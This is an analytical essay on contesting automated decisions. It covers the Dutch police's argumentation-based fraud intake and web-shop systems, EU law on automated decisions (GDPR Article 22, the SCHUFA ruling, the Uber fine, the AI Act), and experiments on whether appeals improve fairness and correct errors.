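Dutch criminal law defines fraud as misleading someone through false contact details, deceptive tricks or an accumulation of lies. *Arguing with incomplete information* (Odekerken, 2024) describes how the system applies this definition. A citizen describes what happened in her own words. A program searches the text for patterns that indicate relevant facts, such as that she paid or that nothing arrived, and shows her what it found so that she can correct it. The corrected facts become premises in a version of ASPIC+. The developers worked with police fraud experts and the Dutch Public Prosecution Service to write 43 rules that lead from these premises to seven possible outcomes, including accepting the report, consulting a human expert, treating the case as a civil dispute and rejecting the report.

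*The National Police Lab AI* (Bex, 2023) gives an invented example. A buyer finds a bicycle on eBay, and the seller says he lives far away and will send it. The buyer pays, receives nothing, and then sees on Facebook that the seller lives nearby. The system extracts three facts: the buyer paid, the bicycle has not arrived, and the seller gave a false location. The false location is evidence of deception. If the buyer has also waited long enough, the system presumes that the seller never sent the bicycle, and the case is probably fraud. A delivery failure would be an exception, because it would explain the missing bicycle without dishonesty.

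The system treats the facts as axioms, which no argument can attack. The buyer can therefore dispute the facts extracted from her text only on the correction screen, before the reasoning starts. This seems reasonable for facts that she supplied herself. But the seller takes no part in the exchange, so if he did send the bicycle, he can say so only if the police later contact him.

### When further questions cannot change the outcome

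Before the system existed, analysts often had to contact people for details missing from their reports. The system collects these details itself and uses a test called stability to determine when to stop asking questions. A conclusion is stable if no further facts the citizen could add would change its status, provided that the full set of facts remains consistent. The conversation ends when all seven outcomes are stable.

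In a simplified version of the bicycle case, fraud is not yet stable after the first message, because the buyer has not said how long she waited. Police policy requires at least five days after the promised delivery date. If she has waited only three days, no further answer can make this a case of fraud, so the system stops and advises her not to report it yet. If she has waited two weeks, the system still has to ask about a delivery failure, but not whether the seller's website was fake, since the false location has already established deception.

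The real system can ask about 15 facts, each of which can be true, false or unknown, giving 3¹⁵ = 14,348,907 combinations. Excluding contradictory ones, such as someone ordering nothing but receiving a fake proof of delivery, leaves 5,443,200. Odekerken, Bex and colleagues (2022) note in *Approximating Stability for Applied Argument-based Inquiry* that testing for stability is CoNP-complete, so it can be very slow. The police use an approximation, which took an average of 1.7 milliseconds in Odekerken's tests on 160,000 sets of facts. Odekerken proves that any conclusion the approximation reports as stable is stable. The approximation may miss some stable conclusions, and the citizen then has to answer an unnecessary question.

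The stability guarantee covers only the existing rules and the 15 facts that the designers thought of. If a citizen knows something else that bears on her case, the system can correctly classify its advice as stable even though a better set of rules would have led to different advice.

### What the citizen is told

In *Explaining arguments at the Dutch National Police*, Borg and Bex worked on explaining why a system accepts or rejects a conclusion by citing the arguments for and against it. The live system uses a simpler method, for which its designers identified the smallest sets of facts sufficient for a rejection and wrote a plain-language sentence for each. When the system advises a citizen against reporting, it shows her the sentence for the first set that matches her facts. In Bex's example, it tells a citizen that her case is not fraud because she did not wait at least five days.

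This explanation is faithful, since the facts it mentions are sufficient for the advice, but it may be incomplete. If two sets match, the citizen learns only one of the reasons against her. She might wait out the five days, return, and only then find out that the police consider the shop trustworthy.

Bex also reports controlled experiments with more than 1,700 participants, in which the system advised that a case was not fraud. When the system gave no explanation, 40% to 60% of participants still filed a report, compared with 20% to 35% when it explained its advice. ALGOPOL's *Research into Value-Sensitive and Transparent Algorithmization in the Police* (2021) describes the Utrecht project behind this research and presents the direct use of its findings as a way to strengthen citizens' trust.

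Explaining the advice not to file a report saves citizens a pointless report when the advice is right, but could make a real victim more likely to give up when it is wrong. The filing rates show that explanations persuade people, but not that they help people recognise bad advice.

### How often is the advice right?

By the time of Odekerken's thesis, people had used the system more than 300,000 times. Its advice agreed with the analysts' decision on about 85% of the reports that people went on to submit. The analysts usually decided without regard to the advice, so this is a fairly independent check. Some of the disagreement arose because the analysts knew more by the time they decided, for instance that other complaints had exposed the shop as fraudulent. However, before the launch, about 76% of reports described crimes, so advising everyone to report would also have agreed with the police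 fairly often.

A larger problem is that the 85% covers only submitted reports. If the system wrongly advised a victim not to report and the victim followed that advice, analysts had nothing to check. The police could estimate how often this happens by having analysts examine a random sample of cases in which the system advised against reporting. Users rated the system 4.3 out of 5 on average in a poll immediately afterwards, but few of them could have known by then whether its advice was correct.

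The system was still in use in November 2025, according to *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud*, its entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. According to the same entry, citizens can always file a report whatever the system advises, and the police process every report. Because the tool works only in Dutch and may be hard for people with limited literacy or computer experience, the police commissioned the research institute TNO to study how understandable and usable it was, and followed TNO's recommendations on language and design.

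A citizen who disagrees with the system's advice can ignore it without having to refute it. This protects her better than many formal rights of appeal would. But the next person with the same facts will get the same advice unless the police notice the disagreement and change a rule.

### Web shops and precedents

The police's second system helps analysts decide whether a web shop is fraudulent. More is at stake for the seller than in the first system, because the police can have a fraudulent shop taken offline. They can also add an honest shop to a list of trusted shops that the intake system uses. If they added a dishonest shop by mistake, the intake system could turn away its victims.

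The classifier collects the shop's web pages and looks for telltale features. If it finds a trustmark logo and the trustmark company has no record of the shop, it infers that the logo is fake. An analyst who sees that the image is not a trustmark can enter this as a fact, which defeats the inference.

Since no statute defines a fraudulent web shop, the system then reasons from precedents. It classifies a shop as fraudulent if its factors are at least as bad as those of a shop that analysts have already judged fraudulent, and as honest if its factors are at least as good as those of a shop they have judged honest. Suppose analysts judged a shop fraudulent because it had unrealistically low prices and an invalid VAT number. The system would also classify a second shop as fraudulent if it had both faults and a false company registration number, and nothing more in its favour than the first.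 If no precedent applies, the system leaves the shop undecided and shows the analyst which facts are worth investigating.

Odekerken's chapter in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2024) describes the classifier as still in development, although the thesis describes both systems as implemented at the police. Bex reports that 90% of its classifications of fraudulent shops were accurate in an informal evaluation, but quotes the reaction "I have to check the website myself anyway". In the published design, only the analyst can make corrections, and the shop's owner, who could lose a business, cannot enter an argument or dispute a precedent.

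Henry Prakken and Rosa Ratsma applied the same model of precedent to decisions made by machine learning. Their method explains a decision by citing a similar case from the training data that had the same outcome. The opposing side can then point out relevant differences, as a lawyer might distinguish an earlier judgment. But the precedent only explains the output, which the learned model produced by other means. Showing that the precedent doesn't apply would discredit the explanation without changing the output, whereas removing a precedent from the police classifier can change its advice.

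### Medical systems and Algocate

In medicine, Anthony Hunter and Matthew Williams developed a method for combining evidence from clinical trials. A result that favours one treatment becomes an argument for it, and stated preferences over outcomes help settle conflicts between arguments. If one drug controls blood pressure better and another has fewer side effects, a patient who minds the side effects more can change the ranking of outcomes and may get a different recommendation. A doctor can also object that a trial was too weak to rely on.

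CONSULT, a British research project, combined health records, readings from wearable sensors and clinical guidelines to support stroke patients. It used argumentation to resolve conflicts between guidelines and took patients' preferences into account. It reached the pilot stage but not routine care.

Algocate would give people affected by a decision more grounds to contest it than the police system does. Its developers, Henin and Le Métayer, distinguish explaining a decision, by describing how a system reached it, from justifying it by a norm outside the system. A borrower refused a loan could cite a norm against penalising parental leave, and Algocate would generate evidence for and against the refusal.

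Freiesleben and colleagues criticise two requirements, complete norms and a ranking of arguments, and both matter in this example. If nobody has specified a norm about parental leave, the borrower has nothing to appeal to. If the system has that norm and another about avoiding defaults, but no ranking of the two, it can present both sides but can't reach an answer. The police system shows that the first requirement is manageable in a narrow field where the law already supplies most of the concepts. Lenders and employers rarely have a single short statute to work from.

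### Why there are so few

Writing the rules takes a long time, and the Dutch intake system took several years. The team had also tried machine learning, but it could not explain its advice well and did not account for information missing from people's reports. The police also had no reliably labelled data to train it on.

Scheffers writes in *Creating an argumentation-based system for fraud detection in law enforcement* (August 2026) that argumentation-based systems are still uncommon in legal practice. Scheffers gave five researchers in AI and law about 75 minutes to write rules for recognising fraud. The three who worked without a language model struggled to see which rules attacked which until they drew the arguments on paper, and they wanted numbers for weak signs such as an offer that seems too good to be true. The other two used ChatGPT, which helped them start quickly but produced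 rules that fitted the example cases too closely. The pair's finished rules contained only reasons for finding fraud, so an accused seller could have disputed the facts but would have had no exception to invoke.

Neither group interpreted the statute entirely correctly. The participants were not criminal lawyers, and Scheffers deliberately set a task too large to finish, so the study is better evidence of where people have difficulty than of how well professionals would do.

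The rules also need updating, partly because fraudsters adapt their shops to whatever the police look for. The Dutch police recently extended their rules to cover attempted fraud, where the buyer realises in time and does not pay. Under the existing rules, not having waited five days counted against a report of fraud, but the experts found it hard to say whether it should also count against a report of attempted fraud. Odekerken's team built a display that shows the effect of adding or removing a fact, and asked the experts to judge sample cases. A planned to-do list for police officers, still a proof of concept, will require experts to update the rules without help from an argumentation specialist.

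An organisation may not want an argument-based system even if it can afford one. Freiesleben and colleagues note that decision makers often have little incentive to give people evidence for challenging their decisions. The Dutch police had other reasons to build their system, which gives them more complete reports and leaves them with fewer follow-up questions. If a citizen rejects its advice, the police only have to process one more report. A lender with a similar system would gain some good customers it had wrongly refused, but it would also have to answer every unsuccessful challenge and defend its rules in public.

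## What does the law let people dispute?

An organisation that gains little from challenges may still have a legal duty to allow them. In the European Union, that duty comes mainly from Article 22 of the GDPR. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the loan applicant's case qualifies if nobody at the bank looked at it.

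An organisation may still leave such a decision to a machine if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards, but they can differ from these three. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

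Article 22 sets no standard for when a challenge must succeed. The applicant can write that parental leave is not a sign of risk, and a bank employee can read her letter, disagree and confirm the refusal. The article does not limit how a bank ranks prudence against equal treatment, though discrimination law might. The applicant has a stronger case if the bank's data are wrong, because another article gives her the right to have them corrected.

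Article 15 lets people ask whether an organisation has made an automated decision about them. If it has, they are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. The organisation normally has one month to respond to a request under either article, but can take two more if the request is complex.

### When a score counts as a decision

Lenders often buy credit scores from other companies, so it can be unclear who made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender negative information about a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, since it only supplied a number.

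The EU Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all applications for consumer loans. The judges were concerned that, if only the lender had made a decision, applicants would be left without protection because they would have to ask the lender for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give.

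According to a Dutch government letter published by the upper house of parliament (Eerste Kamer, 2025), the ruling applies even when a human makes the final decision, if the outcome depends mainly on the score. The ruling doesn't specify how strong the dependence must be. A lender that refused 95% of people with poor scores would probably be covered, but one that refused 60% might not.

### What an explanation must contain

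In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, the same court considered what "meaningful information" requires. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor credit risk in an automated assessment. She wanted to know how the agency had reached that result.

The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand them. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. They reasoned that people need to understand a decision to express their views on it and contest it.

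A counterfactual explanation of this kind may not serve that purpose well because, as Huang and Grote argue, a single one is rarely enough to show that a decision was wrong. The words "actually applied" protect the loan applicant more, since an unfaithful explanation would not meet that standard.

The court also ruled that a company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see, and that may be none of it. The rulings appear to be having some effect. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations in November 2025.

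### How much human involvement is enough?

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might try to avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the system recommends. Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* explains that European guidelines rule this out. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and examine the data relevant to the case. National Law Review likewise describes a genuine reviewer as someone with enough information, authority and ability to depart from the system's recommendation.

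The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has tried to make the test more practical. PPC Land reports that its draft guidance of March 2025 required reviewers to have real power to overrule the system and to use that power when warranted. The press release about the later guidance, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), gives assessing loan applications as an example. In earlier advice (2024), the authority accepted that public bodies may use software to select cases for closer examination without a special law, provided they have dealt with the risk of discrimination beforehand and a person then makes a meaningful assessment.

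An employee who sees only the applicant's score and an "approve" button would fail this test, because the certificate of parental leave could not affect what they did. An employee who could read the certificate and grant the loan might pass. How often reviewers disagree with the system is useful but inconclusive evidence, because reviewers who agree with it 99% of the time may be approving everything without thinking, or the system may be right 99% of the time.

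If the employee's review is genuine and the score was not decisive, Article 22 does not apply, and the applicant loses its right to contest the decision. The GDPR therefore gives her more power to dispute a refusal by a machine than the same refusal by a person. Another law or the bank's own complaints procedure may still let her object.

### The Uber fine

The Dutch authority applied Article 22 on a large scale in August 2026, when it fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began in 2020, when a French human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands.

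Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored drivers' behavior and customer ratings, and temporarily suspended drivers flagged for possible fraud. Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* gives the example of possible unnecessary detours to raise the fare. Low ratings also led to temporary suspension, and the Dutch regulator found that the software permanently deactivated drivers whose ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

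The Dutch authority's announcement said, "There was no human assessment here" (quoted in Paganini, *When the Algorithm Fires You*, 2026). CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention". Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that a human should have looked at the decisions first. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions. Kaamel cites a report by the news service MLex that Uber's reasons were not detailed enough for drivers to understand or challenge a deactivation.

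According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the authority also said that human intervention must be effective and able to change the outcome, and that Uber's was not. That would fit the guidelines, but the authority's announcement describes a simpler case in which no human was involved. The fine is therefore a poor guide for a bank whose employees glance at each score before approving it.

Uber denies part of this account. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. It also said its policies include human review and ways for drivers to dispute a suspension. As Paganini points out, whether Uber had these safeguards between 2018 and 2022 is a question for the appeal.

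Even if it did, a review that a driver requests after the software has blocked an account does not change the fact that software made the original decision. Such an appeal could help Uber only if one of the exceptions applied, most obviously that the decision was necessary for its contract with the driver. Kaamel notes that the announcement does not mention whether Uber relied on an exception. In *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), the law firm Mills & Reeve concludes that companies need a human available to step in when people object. That may not satisfy the Dutch authority, since Verdier's complaint was that nobody had checked the decisions before drivers lost their income.

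Uber also argues that the fine is disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, but this figure covers only one of the five years and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud. PPC Land calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, less than half the legal maximum of 4%.

Uber had appealed the fine and there was no final court decision as of October 2026, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR.

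The fine also does not repay the drivers. Six years after the complaint, PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, told Reuters that it was preparing a class action for compensation.

### The AI Act and changes to Article 22

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, stay aware that they may trust it too much, and disregard or reverse it. Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

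Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on a high-risk system to make a decision that seriously affects them. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, it also applies when a human makes the final decision, so it would cover an applicant whose case an employee had properly reviewed. She would learn why the bank refused her, but the article would not give her a right to have anyone reconsider the decision.

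These rights will take time to become useful. According to National Law Review, the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as credit and employment apply from 2 December 2027, after the EU amended the Act in 2026. It is less clear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before then, because it is in a different chapter from those duties but covers only systems that count as high-risk.

Article 22 may also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. A company could then treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would make it easier for a bank to automate refusals. The proposal keeps the safeguards in the third paragraph, so applicants would still have the right to obtain human intervention and contest the decision. In August 2026, PPC Land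 still described the change as a proposal.

### Britain and South Africa

The United Kingdom has already relaxed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations generally no longer need a contract, consent or a specific law to automate important decisions, although restrictions remain for sensitive data. According to Mills & Reeve, an organisation can instead rely on its legitimate interests if it tells people about the decisions and lets them contest the results and obtain a human review. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling.

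A British loan applicant therefore has much the same right to contest a refusal as a European one. The main difference is that an EU regulator can punish a company for leaving the decision to software without a valid exception, as the Dutch authority did, while a British regulator would usually have to show that the safeguards were missing or inadequate. Mills & Reeve warn that Uber's process would not necessarily have been legal in Britain either.

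South Africans have challenged automated checks through constitutional law. The Social Relief of Distress grant is a small monthly payment for people with almost no income. The government's social security agency checks applicants' eligibility using databases and bank accounts. Two organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, argued that the checks wrongly excluded people, partly because the rules could treat any money entering an account as income. A gift from a relative for a funeral might disqualify someone. The organisations also objected that applicants could not submit new evidence on appeal.

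The High Court in Pretoria ruled in the organisations' favour in January 2025. The government sought to appeal, so the law may not be settled, but the case shows why a right to appeal can be of little use without a right to add evidence. Under a similar rule, the loan applicant could appeal against the refusal but could not send her certificate. The case was also a global challenge, because the organisations attacked the definition of income instead of asking the agency to reconsider one person's application.

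### What an argument graph could contribute

Suppose the bank decides loans with the argument graph from the earlier examples. When the applicant asks for the logic involved, the bank could send her the part that decided her case: her steady income supports the loan, her career break counts against it, and her parental leave is a reply to the point about the break but ranks below prudence. This is short enough to read and more informative than a list of weights. Sending the whole graph could be a mistake, because the Court of Justice has rejected detailed descriptions of every step.

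The graph would have to be the procedure the bank "actually applied". It meets that requirement if it produces the decision, but not if it only approximates a neural network, as the smaller graphs that Peacock and colleagues tested do. If a language model had scored the arguments, the scores would remain unexplained, and neither the SCHUFA nor the Dun & Bradstreet ruling settles whether the graph would then be enough.

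A graph also lets the applicant express her point of view by adding an argument or attacking one. But her legal right to do so does not depend on whether her objection fits the bank's format. If she writes that it is unfair to penalise parents and nobody can decide which argument this attacks, the bank still has to consider it. The bank would therefore need to accept letters as well as entries in the graph.

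Human intervention is harder to reconcile with these systems. Leofante and colleagues want the system itself to assess a challenger's grounds. If the applicant added her certificate and the software recalculated the result, she would receive a second automated decision. That decision might be quick and correct, but under the contract and consent exceptions she could still ask for a person to look at the case. A readable graph would not take the bank outside Article 22 either. If employees nearly always followed the graph's output, the reasoning in the SCHUFA case would apply to it as it does to a score.

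The graph could make a reviewer's work easier by showing which argument the refusal depends on and what would follow if that argument were defeated. This is roughly what Article 14 means by enabling people to interpret a system's output, although whether it helps reviewers catch more mistakes would need to be tested. The bank could also record who added or rejected each argument, so that a regulator could check whether reviewers had ever acted on an applicant's evidence.

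Other duties have little to do with how a system represents its reasons. For example, a driver might be suspended for a suspicious detour that he took because the road was closed. A graph could record the closure as an objection to the inference of fraud, but he would still need someone with the authority to unblock his account, a deadline for their answer, and compensation for the fares he lost.

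The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026, addresses these needs directly. Kaamel explains that a human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and that the company should normally reply in writing within two weeks when a worker asks for a review. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the company must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay adequate compensation. A company does not need an argument graph to meet these duties, and building one would not by itself meet any of them.

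## Do affected people use the chance to contest, and does it help them?

Several experiments have tested whether a right to contest makes an automated decision seem fairer. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) told 267 people about Kim, a fictional customer whose online loan application a bank had rejected. Each participant read one of 24 versions, which varied the loan's purpose (a house or a holiday), whether the bank explained its decision, whether an employee oversaw cases in which the system had little confidence, and what Kim could do next.

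In some versions, the bank allowed no appeal. In others, Kim could object and send more information for the same system to reconsider, or ask a new human reviewer for a fresh decision based on the original information. An earlier study led by Henrietta Lyons had compared similar forms of review, but only with one another, so it could not show whether an appeal is better than none. Yurrita's team included the versions without an appeal to test this.

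Participants rated the process on a scale from −3 to 3. They rated the procedure as fairer when Kim could appeal, and the two kinds of appeal raised ratings by about the same amount. The right to appeal accounted for 14% of the variation in ratings once the effects of the other factors were set aside (partial eta squared = 0.14). Explanations had a larger effect (0.22) on how fair participants found the information Kim received. Human oversight of the original decision made no detectable difference, and the data were about seven times as likely if it had no effect as if it had one.

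The ratings of two aspects of the procedure are less encouraging:

| Average rating | No appeal | Object and add information | New decision by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim had a voice | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Kim could influence the outcome | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

Even with an appeal, participants on average thought that Kim had little say. The appeal had by far its largest effect (effect size 0.46) on whether they thought the decision could be corrected, and that question is close to asking whether they had noticed the appeal. The comparison may also slightly overstate the benefit of appeals, because in the versions without one, the bank ruled it out for lack of time, which could annoy people more than a letter that did not mention appeals.

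*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment on social media moderation in which none of the appeal designs made decisions seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal, or made people feel more in control. However, *AppealMod* (2023) points out that the participants were responding to hypothetical scenarios in which their written appeals could not change the result. Kim's story, by contrast, stopped before any appeal began. People may value the prospect of an appeal and get little comfort from losing one, but loans and social media posts differ in too many ways for these two experiments to show whether that is true.

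### Feeling fairly treated and getting the right decision

The bank refused Kim the loan in every version of the story, and participants never learned whether Kim would have repaid it. The higher ratings therefore don't measure whether the bank was right. A bank could probably earn similar ratings by offering an appeal and rejecting everyone who used it, at least until people learned that appeals never succeeded.

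People also tend to find a process fairer when it gives them what they want. Yurrita and colleagues used a fictional applicant partly to reduce this bias. The same bias may also help explain why so many people want a human to hear their appeal. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, suggest that people want control over the process to improve their chances of a favourable result, and expect a human reviewer to be easier to influence than an algorithm. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives preferred human review more strongly. Applicants with a genuine certificate of parental leave and applicants with a forged one both have good reason to want a reviewer they can persuade.

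In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2023) found that explanations based on a model's input features affected how fair people thought the model was, and that these views were related to how readily people followed its recommendations. But the explanations did not help people tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

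A correct decision can also seem unfair. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, found that people worried about arbitrariness, generalisation and indignity in automated decisions. A borrower may be offended at being treated as one of a type even when the prediction about her is accurate. People can reasonably care how an institution treats them as well as what it decides. In Kim's case, ratings of the procedure predicted overall fairness much better than ratings of the information did. But to know whether its appeals correct mistakes, an institution has to check the decisions themselves.

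### Can people find the point to dispute?

Before the main experiment, Yurrita's team showed 58 people five explanations of a refused home loan and asked which two would best help someone contest the refusal. The most popular, with 29% of the choices, combined a counterfactual with a list showing how much each piece of information had counted for or against the applicant. An even split would have given each explanation 20%. The counterfactual alone received 17%, and an example of a similar past case received 15%.

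These are preferences, and the participants did not have to use the explanations to find a mistake. Such comparisons also call for caution because a refused customer normally sees only one style of explanation, and in three experiments by Binns and colleagues, style affected people's sense of justice mainly when they saw several.

When asked what they would dispute, 28 of the 58 people named the factors behind the decision or their weights. An argumentation framework could accommodate most such objections. Another ten objected to the use of AI, which is harder to represent as an attack on a particular argument. The people who wrote appeals for Vaccaro and colleagues also went beyond the decision, questioning the goal of content moderation, its automation, and the system's inconsistency. Showing inconsistency requires comparison with other cases, so a framework that shows people only the arguments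 in their own case would not be enough.

People may also struggle to put a sound complaint into words. According to *AppealMod*, many social media users do not know what to say in an appeal or how to persuade moderators. Some researchers recommend a structured form that shows what the moderators will consider. A bank could serve the same purpose by printing the critical questions in its refusal letter, but it would have to leave room for other objections, or it would only collect the ones it had already thought of.

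An argument graph could also guide people who want to contest a decision, because it shows which claims the decision depends on. The experiments on Yin and colleagues' algorithm, ArgEval and the Dutch police system did not test whether this works for people without training. Even the researchers in Scheffers's small study had trouble following attacks between rules, but they were writing the rules, and reading a finished graph may be easier.

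A direct test would give people a decision with a deliberate mistake, present the reasons as a graph, as ordinary text or in a dialogue, and count how many people disputed the mistaken step. It should also include correct decisions, because otherwise a format that led people to object to everything would look like a success.

More detail may not help. Of the 134 participants who saw an explanation of Kim's refusal, 51 asked for further information about the process or the system, while 23 warned that more information could make the explanation harder to understand. Showing a short explanation and letting people ask for more detail could serve both groups.

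### What people say they need

*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people who had rented out their homes to short-term visitors. The interviewers asked them to imagine that an algorithm had flagged them for doing so illegally. Amsterdam had designed but not deployed such an algorithm, which would estimate the probability of an illegal rental after someone reported an address.

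The interviewees wanted to talk to officials and outside advisers to make sense of the information, and to have support from the city and from others in the same position, rather than contest a decision alone with a form. They also wanted to know who was responsible for the decision. A diagram of arguments could show them why the system had flagged them, but not which official had chosen the data or could lift a penalty. The interviewees had a home to rent out and were imagining an accusation, so someone who has just lost a benefit payment may need more help than they did.

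In *Contestability For Content Moderation*, Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021) ran nine workshops in which 33 people from affected groups designed improvements. The participants were artists, people of colour, and lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people. In their designs, they called for better representation of groups like theirs, better communication and more compassion.

One case they discussed shows why compassion and speed might matter. Francie Latour was shopping for groceries when a man directed a racist insult at her two young sons. She described the incident on Facebook and quoted his words. Facebook deleted the post within 20 minutes, before more than two friends could respond. A successful appeal could have restored the post a week later, but she had wanted her friends' support that day.

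Of the 267 participants who read about Kim, 75 asked for more human involvement, whether or not an employee already oversaw the system, and 47 wanted applicants to be able to discuss their case with someone. But 47 valued the speed of an automated decision, which would let Kim look for a loan elsewhere, and 44 discussed the merits and drawbacks of a standard process that treats everyone alike. An appeal can reconcile some of these wishes, because the bank can apply the same quick procedure to everyone and then give individual attention to those who ask for it.

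### Individual and collective challenges

Winning an appeal helps the person who brought it, but may not help others with the same problem. Facebook once required people to use their real names, and its software systematically suspended Native Americans with surnames such as Lone Hill and Brown Eyes. As Vaccaro and colleagues recount, many of them appealed, but Facebook did not change the software. Lance Brown Eyes got his name back and told the *Washington Post* that others were still facing the same discrimination. Facebook changed its process only after the community went to the press.

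The appeals corrected individual suspensions but not the wider problem. A reviewer who sees one suspended account can conclude that Brown Eyes is a real name, but needs to see many to notice that the software is treating a whole people's names as false. Lyons and colleagues found that few submissions to the Australian consultation had asked whether existing forms of review, which institutions designed to catch human errors, would suit algorithmic decisions. The Facebook case suggests that reviewing files one at a time does not suit them well, since software can repeat one mistake across thousands of accounts.

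Groups can share evidence and the cost of a challenge. The French complaint against Uber and the South African case about the definition of income both challenged practices that affected far more people than any one appeal would have covered.

A group cannot always prove its case from its members' experiences, though. Suppose 50 parents join a campaign after a bank refuses them loans because of career breaks. Their refusals do not show how often the bank refuses such parents, because those who got loans had no reason to join. The campaign needs the bank's figures for all applicants, or an independent body that can examine them.

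### What appeal figures can show

The same difficulty affects official statistics on appeals. Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 applications in a year, 1,000 of the applicants appeal, and reviewers reverse 800 of those refusals. The 80% reversal rate covers only the refusals that were appealed, and nobody has checked the other 9,000. If the reviewers judged every appeal correctly, the error rate across all 10,000 refusals could be anywhere from 8%, if the unchecked refusals were all right, to 98%, if they were all wrong.

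People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the refusals that nobody appealed would be lower than 80%. But some people with equally strong cases don't appeal because they don't know they can, find the prospect too daunting, or have already borrowed elsewhere. The bank could estimate the error rate by reviewing a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. If 30 out of 300 were wrong, it could estimate that about 900 of the 9,000 were wrong, which would bring the total number of wrong refusals to 1,700, or 17% of all refusals.

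A reversal does not always mean the original decision was wrong given the evidence the bank had. Many of the 800 might have won by sending documents the bank had never seen. That would suggest the bank should ask for those documents earlier rather than replace its model. Reviewers can also be wrong, or grant appeals to keep valuable customers.

The totals may also include decisions that no machine made. Suppose software made 6,000 of the refusals and employees made 4,000, and 700 of the 800 reversals concerned the employees' decisions. Reviewers would then have overturned 17.5% of the employees' refusals and fewer than 2% of the software's. Social media figures can also mix human and automated decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues explain that software or users flag posts and a human moderator usually reviews them, although some platforms switched almost entirely to automated review during the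 COVID-19 pandemic. Judging the software requires separate counts of decisions, appeals and reversals for the cases it decided alone.

### Who bears the burden?

Even an appeals process that never makes a mistake can increase inequality if one group appeals more often than another. Suppose a bank's software wrongly refuses loans to 100 people who can get legal help and 100 who cannot. If 60 of the first group appeal and only 20 of the second, and reviewers correct every mistake brought to them, 40 people in the first group and 80 in the second are still without a loan.

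The software also often treats groups differently. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) cites research finding that political conservatives, transgender people and African Americans have their content and accounts moderated more often than other users. Vaccaro and colleagues report that researchers at Instagram found its systems were 50% more likely to automatically disable the accounts of users of colour. People in these groups therefore have more decisions to contest and must spend more time doing so, though these differences do not show how many of the decisions were wrong.

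Formal rights will not remove this disadvantage. Freiesleben and colleagues expect most disputes over algorithmic decisions to be settled by negotiation between the person and the institution rather than in court. Someone who writes confidently or can credibly threaten to sue is likely to negotiate better.

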